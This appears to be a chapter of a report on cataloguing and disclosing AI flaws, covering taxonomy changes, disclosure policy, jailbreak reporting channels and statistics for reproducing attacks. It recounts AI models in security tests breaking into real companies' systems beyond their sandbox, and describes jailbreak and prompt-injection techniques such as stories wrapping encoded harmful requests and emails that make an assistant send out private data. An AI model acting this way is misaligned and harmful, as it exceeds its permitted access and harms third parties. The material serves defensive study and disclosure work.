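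OWASP published the latest edition of its list on 4 August 2026, according to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It kept all ten categories but moved eight of them. It also renamed system prompt leakage as hidden context exposure, so that the category covers any hidden material an attacker can get the model to reveal. Old records still fit because the new definition includes the old one, but a rise in the count after 2026 could reflect the wider definition.

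The rankings make poor identifiers because they change between editions. Output handling was second in 2023, fifth in 2025 and tenth in 2026, while sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth to second in 2025 and stayed there. A record labelled only "OWASP number 2" could refer to either category, depending on the edition.

In December 2025 OWASP released a separate list for agentic applications, in which a model acts with some autonomy. The list is too new for anyone to know how well its categories will last. It already overlaps with the main list, where excessive agency rose to third in 2026 as developers gave models more tools. A catalogue can keep its own identifiers and link its classes to both lists, noting the edition of each.

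MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has changed much more often. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists eighteen updates between June 2021 and October 2025, or about one every three months. ATLAS classifies attacks at two levels, using a different basis for each. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, tactics describe why an attacker does something at a given stage, and techniques describe how.

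In September 2025 ATLAS had 15 tactics and 66 techniques. Vectra AI, a security vendor, counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November version. The techniques increased by more than a quarter in about two months, while only one tactic was added. Many of the new techniques involve AI agents. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* names two from version 5.4.0, released in February 2026: publishing a poisoned tool for agents to use, and escaping through an agent's tools to the computer that runs it. AI Era cautions that its version numbers and counts come mostly from Vectra AI and need checking against MITRE's own log.

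A catalogue that grows fast can fill with techniques that nobody uses outside a laboratory. In September 2025 MITRE added a field to its catalogue for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. The lowest level, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked in research. A maintainer can add a technique early and raise its level later without moving it to another category.

More software is also starting to depend on these categories. Security tools can load ATLAS data automatically, and MITRE (2026) is building a knowledge graph (a linked database of the catalogue) to supply a planned AI agent. A program that matches categories by number probably won't detect that a number has a new name, though a person might notice.

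### Splits and retirements in older schemes

MITRE is careful when it retires a category from CWE, its list of software weaknesses. It keeps the page, marks the title as deprecated, and explains where the content went. For example, CWE-247 duplicated CWE-350, so its page now sends readers to CWE-350. MITRE will not reuse the number 247, so a report from fifteen years ago that cites it still makes sense.

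MITRE also warns people against labels that are too broad. It marks each CWE entry as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited for labelling real vulnerabilities. CWE-74, the general entry for injection, is discouraged because people often choose it when a narrower entry would fit. Even so, EchoLeak's official label was changed to CWE-74. A catalogue can go further than warnings and have its software accept only its narrowest categories. An attack that fits none of them can then wait with the status "unplaced", which should not become a category.

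ATT&CK is MITRE's older catalogue of attackers' behaviour in computer networks. In April 2026 MITRE split one of the catalogue's tactics, Defense Evasion, in two. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes the new tactics as Stealth, for attackers who hide while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment, for attackers who disable or damage those tools. Some techniques belong to both.

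Splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment was reasonable because the two tactics have different consequences for defenders, but the numbering was not. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one. An old record of an attacker switching off antivirus software, filed under TA0005, now appears to be about hiding.

MITRE did much to limit the damage. Its April *Updates* (2026) links to guidance on moving to the new tactics and to changelogs that people and software can read. Its *Version History* keeps old editions of the ATT&CK site at permanent addresses. Anyone who recorded the ATT&CK version can therefore look up what a category's number meant at the time. Without the version, they have to work it out from the record's date.

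Retired categories sometimes come back. In October 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026), MITRE restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11, nine versions earlier. A year before, according to SecurityWeek, it had restored another mobile technique, the abuse of accessibility features, which it had retired in version 7. A lack of recent reports is a weak reason to retire an attack category. It is better to note that lack in the category's entry and retire only duplicates and mistakes.

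### Changing a scheme without breaking old records

These cases suggest a procedure for changing a live catalogue.

1. Give every category a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on its rank, name or position in the tree. Never reuse one, even for half of the old category.
2. When an attack is hard to place, first try to clarify the definitions. Split a category if it mixes manipulations that need different defences and if one written criterion separates them. Merge two categories if trained reviewers cannot reliably tell them apart.
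3. After a split, retire the old identifier and create a new one for each part. After a merge, keep one identifier and make the other point to it. Leave the old definitions readable in both cases.
4. Log the date, the reason, the old and new identifiers, and the rule for moving records, in a form that software can read.
5. Add the new label to each affected record without deleting the old one, and note which version of the scheme each label comes from.
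6. Have two people independently reclassify a random sample of the moved records, and correct the rule if they find many errors.

Maple and colleagues reclassified their entire collection after each change, which is practical for a research corpus but may not be for a large catalogue. Suppose a category is split and a program moves the 4,000 affected records. If two reviewers check 200 of them at random and find no errors, the maintainer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%, or 60 records. If they find ten errors, the likely rate is about 5%, or 200 records, and the program's sorting rule needs more work.

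A log does not have to be long. Judging by the definitions in the two papers, part of one for the change from version 0.5 to version 0.7 of the MLCommons taxonomy might look like this:

| Version 0.5 | Version 0.7 | What to do with old records |
|---|---|---|
| Template-based, fictional scenario | Role play and templates, or misleading context | Check each one |
| Encoding-based, cipher | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Move automatically |
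| Encoding-based, changed characters | Usually perturbation | Move, then check a sample |
| Encoding-based, language with little training data | None | Keep the old label and mark as out of scope |
| Optimisation-based, added suffix | Perturbation, edits designed for reuse | Move, then check a sample |

Maintainers are most likely to omit the fourth row. Without it, translation attacks would vanish from the statistics, and a later reader might conclude that the attacks had stopped working.

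### A hybrid attack

Suppose someone reports a jailbreak that asks a model to play a character in a story. The character receives an encoded message that decodes to a harmful request. The attack fits role play and templates because of the story, and encoding tricks because of the message.

Maple and colleagues deferred one group of prompts to a future version, those that combine techniques with none clearly dominant, but a catalogue has to include every working attack. Giarrusso and colleagues, who had 48 students attack an Italian model in 1,364 conversations, designed their labels to capture combinations of techniques. This makes sense for conversations that averaged almost three hostile prompts each. But if every label counts equally, the category totals add up to more than the number of attacks.

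One way to find the dominant technique is to remove each part and test what remains. Imagine these results from 20 attempts per version:

| Version of the attack | Successes on system A | Successes on system B |
|---|---|---|
| Story with the coded request | 14 | 11 |
| Story with the request in plain words | 3 | 10 |
| Coded request without the story | 13 | 0 |

The attack's success comes almost entirely from the code on system A and from the story on system B. Real systems could easily differ in this way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes that a weak model may fail to understand an encoded request, while a stronger one will understand it and comply unless its safety training covered that kind of encoding. Because the dominant mechanism can depend on the system, a maintainer who files by test results might have to move the attack whenever a new model comes out.

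A rule that reviewers can apply to the attack's text alone is more stable. For example, the maintainer could decide that the outermost layer determines the main label. The story surrounds the coded message, so this attack goes under role play and templates, with encoding as a secondary label. Counts use only the main label, while searches use both. The maintainer records the results of the removal tests in the dated instances for systems A and B, where the developer of system A can see that blocking the story would barely help.

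The rule is somewhat arbitrary, and it will count some successes as role play when they came from encoding. If more stories with coded requests arrive, and they get past defences that stop either technique alone, the combination probably deserves its own leaf. The maintainer would then give it a new identifier, log the change, and keep "role play and templates" on the original record as its earlier label.

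## Receiving reports and disclosing them

A maintainer can only classify attacks that somebody reports. Software security has an established process for handling reports, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the affected vendors first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called the embargo. This works best when a flaw has an owner who can confirm it, fix it and tell customers what to install. Flaws in AI models often don't meet one or more of these conditions.

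### The software procedure and where it breaks down

In software, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the vendor's security team or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The report usually includes a demonstration, such as a file that crashes the program. For a jailbreak, the demonstration is the harmful answer. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon has to send the explanation, or a redacted copy, to prove it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model produced sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

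The vendor then confirms the flaw by repeating the researcher's steps. Anthropic pays no reward for a security report that lacks the detail needed to do this. Repeating the steps is less reliable for a model, because its answers vary between runs. If an attack works one time in five, a developer who tries it three times will miss it about half the time and may wrongly reject the report. A developer may also wrongly accept a report, because a few bad answers may reflect only the normal error rate or a biased choice of examples. Cattell and colleagues therefore want reports to meet a statistical standard.

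The developer also needs to know exactly what the researcher used. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues studied ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

Next, the finder or the coordinator notifies other vendors whose products share the flaw. When the flaw is in a common software library, vendors can check whether their products include that library. But a jailbreak can work on models that share no code, and the only way to find out which models it affects is to try it on each of them. There is also no full list of companies to warn because, as Longpre and Appel note, companies often build models into their products without the public knowing.

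The embargo gives vendors time to prepare a fix. When Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data in 2023, they gave OpenAI the customary 90 days before publishing. Anthropic sets shorter embargoes for flaws it finds in other people's software. It aims to share details with defenders after 30 days if a flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days if it is not, or once a patch is out. During an embargo, users remain exposed without knowing it. That risk is usually justified if it allows time for a patch, but not if no patch is coming and the developer has no other use for the time.

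A software vendor fixes a flaw by changing the faulty code. For a model, Cattell and colleagues list the options as retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Developers can also put filters around a model, though people disagree about how quickly these stop a jailbreak. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

In software disclosure, the vendor and the researcher finally publish an advisory so that customers can protect themselves. The customers of a jailbroken chatbot usually have nothing to install, and full details would help attackers use the same method on any model that is still vulnerable. Publication is also a weaker remedy when the vendor rejects a report, because outsiders can check a published software flaw for themselves but can't check a flaw in a hosted model that the developer has since changed.

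### Early proposals for AI

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a version of the procedure for AI called coordinated flaw disclosure. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Each vendor would publish a document stating what its system is for, with measurable targets where possible, and listing the known problems it does not expect to solve within a year. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise to flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand. Someone reporting a flaw would submit example inputs and outputs and argue that they break such a promise.

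The vendor would first check that the examples support the report, then decide whether the behaviour falls within scope. If it rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine the vendor's confidential data. This matters when the vendor claims that the reporter picked unrepresentative examples, and only the vendor can prove it. After accepting a report, the vendor would keep the examples and rerun them automatically and periodically.

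This gives both sides something definite to argue about, but it also lets vendors limit their obligations by promising little. Cattell and colleagues noticed this problem with Mistral, whose card for a base model was too sparse for the process to work. They responded with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope if enough people adopt it, even if the vendor never intended it. They did not specify how many people would be enough.

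In 2025, Longpre and Appel set out proposals from a group of 34 researchers. The group designed a standard report that includes the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and, for flaws in a model's output, how often the bad output appears. Because outputs vary between runs, a developer can use that rate to work out how many attempts it needs to reproduce the flaw.

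The group also asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testing. Terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and either ban could cover ordinary safety research if read broadly. The third proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone involved in the repair, from data suppliers to app developers, set embargo lengths for sensitive flaws, and handle requests for more time. Reporters would then not have to work out whom to tell, which is hardest for transferable flaws.

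### FLARE-AI and its audit of twelve systems

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026, puts part of this into practice. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security agencies and AI incident databases. They found five recurring problems and designed a response to each.

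| Problem | What they found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. | Lists 15 systems and explains when to use each |
| Scope and categories differ | Some systems accept only vulnerabilities or only incidents, and their categories of harm do not match. | Accepts any flaw and sorts it with a few yes/no questions |
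| Forms collect different details | The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53. Only two forms ask whether the flaw is already public. | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
| Recipients rarely share reports | There is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. | Produces one machine-readable report for many recipients |
| Illegal material gets little guidance | Few systems tell reporters what to do with child sexual abuse material. | Asks about it at the start and directs reporters to the authorities |

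The fourth problem is the most serious for a failure catalogue, because a report that stays with one company may never reach it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations.

FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software disclosures. Specialists there review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and companies that build on the model, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also assign CVE numbers and publish notes about the flaw. This route gives AI researchers access to people with long experience of multi-vendor cases. The route probably suits flaws in products, such as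 EchoLeak, better than jailbreaks, which may not qualify for a CVE number.

At launch, FLARE-AI was a demo that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. Reporters had to download the report and send it to any other organisation themselves. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and they consulted mainly people in North America and Europe. The tool also does not format reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office.

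FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so attackers have no collection of unfixed flaws to steal. Without a central store, however, the tool cannot detect duplicate reports of the same attack. A catalogue's maintainer could detect duplicates, but only if the reports were also sent to them.

### What developers accept now

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reviewed the channels that developers offer for reporting jailbreaks and concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training programme MATS and has reported jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

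OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes that pay researchers to find jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from discussing a jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after the company has fixed it. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

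Anthropic has a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking. It invites security researchers to submit any they find in its model Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without signing an NDA, that researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and that they can tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and covers only Claude Fable 5.

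Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports of three, sending reports of forbidden content to other channels. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those channels, they found a "thumbs-down" button under each answer and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither lets a researcher describe the method behind a jailbreak, and neither guarantees a response. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

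An email address can still be better than nothing. In 2024 Anthropic invited anyone who found a safety problem in its models to email it enough detail to replicate the problem, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. If the mailbox is still in use, that would weaken Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak. But their main complaint would stand, because an address alone doesn't let researchers know whether anyone will act on their report or when they may publish it.

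Reporting channels also change. Anthropic, for example, has closed an older disclosure programme on HackerOne and now directs reports to its security bounty. A maintainer who keeps a list of channels should date each entry and check that it is still current before sending anything sensitive.

### The case against confidentiality, and the case for it

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix could help attackers, but they object to nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) that never expire. Under a normal embargo, a researcher stays silent for a few months and can still tell other affected companies in private. An indefinite NDA also keeps governments and customers from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. Some capable researchers may refuse to sign and post their findings on social media instead, which would defeat the purpose of the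 agreement.

They also object to developers grading reports against their own unpublished criteria, since a developer that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to play down successful attacks. They suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports at all, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Their evidence for this is indirect, consisting of a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill that would have limited developers' liability.

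Google argues that jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a programme built around quick fixes is unsuitable for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about the time needed, a developer that plans to spend years on a problem still needs good examples of it. The long timescale is therefore a better reason to decline to pay for reports, or to promise no date for a fix, than to give people no way to describe the attack.

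Anthropic's dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can also have a reasonable objection to how others rate a finding. The US government suspended access to the model within days of its launch, after a report of a jailbreak that got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that in the one case where Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. The dispute was about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. An independent reviewer could have repeated the comparison, but that is hard to arrange under an NDA or during a public dispute.

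It is less clear why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and strict about biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure after the suspension, not the severity of the risk. Another possible reason is that a software company that learns of a vulnerability can patch it faster than anyone can protect a population against a new pathogen. This would justify keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but not forbidding researchers to disclose, after a jailbreak is fixed, that it had existed.

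### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes immediately. NDAs should keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but let researchers give a general account once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They should also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their grading criteria and preferably let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They should accept reports on many kinds of harm, and do so all year, since some bounties run for only a month or two.

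A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has accepted reports of software flaws and arranged embargoes since 1988. The clearinghouse would check submitters' identities, grade their reports by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund that developers provide. It would also publish figures on how often each model fails and how long each repair takes.

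The clearinghouse would do more than the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel described, which would route reports and manage delays but not pay researchers. Its independent grading would help with disputes like the one over Fable 5. However, it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, and it would depend on money from the companies whose safeguards it graded. Its figures for time to repair would also be meaningful only if people agreed on what counts as repaired. A model could be counted as repaired when one prompt stopped working, even if close variants still succeeded.

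### Transluce's line between two kinds of flaw

Some failures don't need an embargo. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which took its current form in August 2026.

Transluce counts a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. The category includes ordinary software flaws and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about these before it tells the public. For systems already in public use, it generally waits no more than 60 days before going public, unless it agrees to an extension with a developer that is making a genuine effort. It may also warn other developers whose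 systems could have the same flaw.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation and poor responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the delay, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for instance, immediate publication may do more good than a private warning, because attackers gain little from the news and users could switch to a safer product.

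The distinction is useful because it depends on what a delay would achieve, but it doesn't settle how to treat a universal jailbreak with no specific fix. Such a jailbreak fails the third condition for a security vulnerability, even though Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of one. Publishing it would still be dangerous if it were classed as a behavioural flaw. In practice, an exception covers this case by letting Transluce withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can patch the system, and tell developers more than it tells the public.

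Another exception is that Transluce sometimes tests systems under contracts that could prevent it from following its own policy. This problem may be common. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what these evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. A maintainer who receives a report from a contracted tester should ask early what the contract allows.

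### One problem at Irregular, four disclosures

In 2026 four competing companies learned of a shared problem and disclosed it separately. Irregular, a security company, ran hacking exercises for AI developers in which a model had to break into a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected by mistake. Some models broke into real companies' systems, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one case in which the invented target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case.

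| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents in its own test records. |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to reach the three organisations its models had broken into. |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account. |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account. |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms an incident. |
| 18 September | News breaks that Google has confirmed three break-ins by Gemini. |

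Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular said all four disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. But in Anthropic's case, at least, the developer warned Irregular. Constantin argues that the shared cause, a badly configured test environment, suggests a problem with a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of their models would suggest something about the models' abilities.

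No coordinator could give the public that explanation at the start. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August, when three companies were already known to be involved, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem. Irregular's later review gave no total either. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular argued that the cases were not materially separate incidents because the activity came from a single test scenario. Anthropic, however, had described three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one.

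A catalogue should follow Woodward's distinction. The maintainer should record the open internet connection once, as the shared weakness, and link it to a separate dated instance for each of the four break-ins. Readers can then see both how many organisations were harmed and that the break-ins had a common cause.

Irregular says the problem is no longer active, so the delay before Google's confirmation may not have left anyone exposed to that fault. But a joint notice in early August could have listed the affected developers, described the error and given other testing companies a reason to check their own machines. It could also have helped the victims, who might not know they had been attacked. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the break-in.

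### When nobody can fully fix the flaw

Irregular could at least disconnect its machines, but a maintainer will often have a report of a jailbreak or prompt injection that developers can make harder to carry out but cannot eliminate. A maintainer who waited for a complete fix would never publish, so they need another way to decide when the embargo ends. The following procedure draws on Transluce's policy and the proposals above.

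1. Protect the evidence. Let as few people as possible see harmful answers, and accept a redacted copy if it is enough to judge the report. Refuse child sexual abuse material and direct the reporter to the authorities. Ask whether the reporter has signed an NDA and whether the attack is already public, because an embargo on a public attack protects very little.
2. Repeat the attack enough times to estimate how often it works, then try it on other developers' current models where their terms allow. If a developer disputes the result, ask an independent specialist to review it.
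3. Notify every developer whose system fails, on the same day, along with any companies known to build on those systems. Let each of them know that the others have the report.
4. Ask what each developer can do short of a full fix. It might add a filter, restrict what the model can access, watch for accounts that use the attack or warn its customers. If any of these would help, set a date, with 60 days as a reasonable default. Extend it only for a developer that can show progress. If nobody can do anything useful, there is no reason to wait.
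5. Decide how much to publish by considering who would use the information. If it would mainly help users choose or configure a product, publish the details. If it would mainly help attackers, publish the class of attack, the systems affected and the result, and give the working method only to those who can defend against it. In the most dangerous cases, even the class may be too informative, and the maintainer should brief governments privately.
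6. Publish on the agreed date even if a developer objects, and include its reply. Mark the entry "partly mitigated" or "no known fix", and set a date for another test.

A flaw should not get lower priority because it is hard to fix. In its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic treats the lack of a near-term fix as a possible reason to raise a rating.

Suppose a universal jailbreak works in 40% of attempts on models from three developers. The first adds a filter within two weeks, and the rate on its model falls to 5%. The second expects its next model to resist the attack, but won't release it for five months. The third does not reply. On day 60 the maintainer publishes the class of attack and the latest results for the first and third developers, but not the prompts. The second can have more time if it adds a temporary filter or restricts the riskiest uses, which would give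 its customers some protection until the new model is released. The third gets no extension because it hasn't replied, so the maintainer has no reason to think that waiting would help.

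## Writing an entry, reproducing it and testing it again

A maintainer has to check that a reported failure is real before turning the report into an entry. Nobody made that check for a batch of CVE records that appeared in July 2026.

### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

Someone used a single account on the code-sharing site GitHub to publish advisories for 55 vulnerabilities, many in the database program SQLite. The resulting CVE records reached the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, with severity scores as high as 9.8 out of 10. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, an analysis for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the 55 were fabrications, apparently written by an AI.

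Berger checked each of six of the SQLite records against the source code of the version it named, then compiled the program and ran the demonstration that came with the advisory. None of the demonstrations triggered a flaw. One record cited line 3,555 of a file that was only 2,706 lines long, and another described a fix to a file that had not changed.

Berger says that no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce a flaw. Coopersmith (2026) says in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other organisations that number flaws in other people's code trust requesters to have verified the flaws, often because they lack the money or the software to check. SQLite's founder, Hipp (2026), says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the program's developers and that it demands far more validation to remove a record than to publish one.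 MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, apparently including the one advisory that described a real bug.

A rejected record can still mislead people. *CVE-2026-51296*, a page in the software company Red Hat's database, describes an invented flaw as though it existed before noting that SQLite's developers have called it fictitious. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, thinks AI agents that repair software are the most likely to be fooled. Such an agent could change working code to fix a flaw that isn't there.

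A false jailbreak report is even easier to write than a false software bug report, since it needs only a made-up conversation, and outsiders have no source code to compare it with. The best check is to run the attack and keep the submission marked as unconfirmed until the attack works. Because a model's answers vary, one failed attempt doesn't prove that the report is false.

### What an entry records

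An entry should let a stranger repeat the maintainer's test. This invented example concerns an assistant that reads and answers email:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Class and technique | An email makes an assistant send out private data; the instruction imitates a system notice | Recognising repeats and warning makers of similar products |
| System and version | Web version of the assistant, with the model's dated identifier | Telling users whether the entry concerns them |
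| Date | 3 March 2026 | Narrowing down the version if the developer doesn't disclose it |
| Settings | Default temperature (how randomly the model picks words) | Repeating the test under the same conditions |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the whole inbox; sends mail without approval | Judging the possible harm and noticing if it grows |
| Attempts and success rate | 12 of 30 (40%); 0 of 30 without the hidden instruction | Comparing later tests |
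| How success was judged | The log shows an email to the attacker; a person checked each case | Separating changes in the model from changes in scoring |
| Mitigation | None yet; the developer plans a filter | Telling users what protection exists |
| Last test | 3 March 2026; next due when the filter arrives | Showing how old the evidence is |

Further fields would hold a severity rating. The entry should always give the success rate with the number of successes and attempts, because a rate based on few attempts is imprecise. For example, 12 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%.

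The version is often the hardest field to fill in. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered identifiers, but a general name can refer to a series of models. The model behind "deepseek-chat" changed through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one the company had evaluated. The maintainer should also record who hosted the model. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have those filters.

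The 30 attempts without the hidden instruction are a control. Without them, a maintainer might blame the attack for failures that would have happened without it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for example, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe responses less often under attack than when testers made the same requests plainly.

LVE, an earlier project to build a CVE-style list for language models, had a good format for repeating tests. Starlog's article *LVE* describes records that contain a prompt template, the model and its settings, and a checker, which is a small program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Contributors add dated examples with the full prompt and response. But they save the successes, so the examples don't show how often an attack works, since 50 successes could come from 60 attempts or 6,000. The sample record also has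 no field for tools, permissions or mitigations, and the project does not automatically rerun its tests when a new model comes out.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue from a US non-profit, does more to collect and classify failures. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a rebuild that added 277 reports. AVID has separate formats for reports and vulnerabilities, but for now it keeps every new submission as a report because there is no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. Users can label the same evidence under several schemes, including CVSS and ATLAS. They can also avoid filling in a long form by submitting a web address and having an AI agent draft a report from the page, but the agent might produce an equally tidy report from an invented advisory. A maintainer could combine AVID's separation of evidence from labels with LVE's replayable tests, and also record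 the failed attempts.

### How many attempts are enough

If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 attempts.

If all n attempts to reproduce an entry fail, the maintainer can still calculate an upper limit on the true success rate, p. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, or roughly 3/n.

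| Attempts, all failed | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Chance that an attack with a 10% success rate would have shown up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 29 | 10% | 95% |
| 60 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |

A single failed attempt should never close an entry, since even an attack that works 95% of the time fails once in twenty. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 2,679 successful attacks from a public prompt injection competition and ran them again. Many failed even on the model they had originally beaten, although at least half of those that had beaten Claude and GPT models still worked on them. People report an attack just after it has worked, so the reported result tends to overstate its reliability. The maintainer should count only attempts made after that first success.

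The same jailbreak prompt can work on one try and fail on the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tried each prompt ten times and found that nearly one in five swung between the lowest and highest possible scores. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least ten samples per prompt, which it found 98% reliable. That figure is an average that includes many prompts that give the same result every time, so an attack that seldom works needs more samples.

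In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Their strictest judge for these requests found no harmful answers when they made each request once. When they made each one 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated.

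The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Sixty attempts with the same random seed may produce the same answer sixty times, which provides no more evidence than one attempt. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but tests the system under conditions its users may never encounter. The maintainer should normally use the product's default settings.

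### When the judge changes

More attempts also give the judge (the person or program that scores the answers) more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in a hundred as a success, 60 attempts on a fully repaired system will produce at least one false success 45% of the time. A person should therefore read any answer that would reopen an entry.

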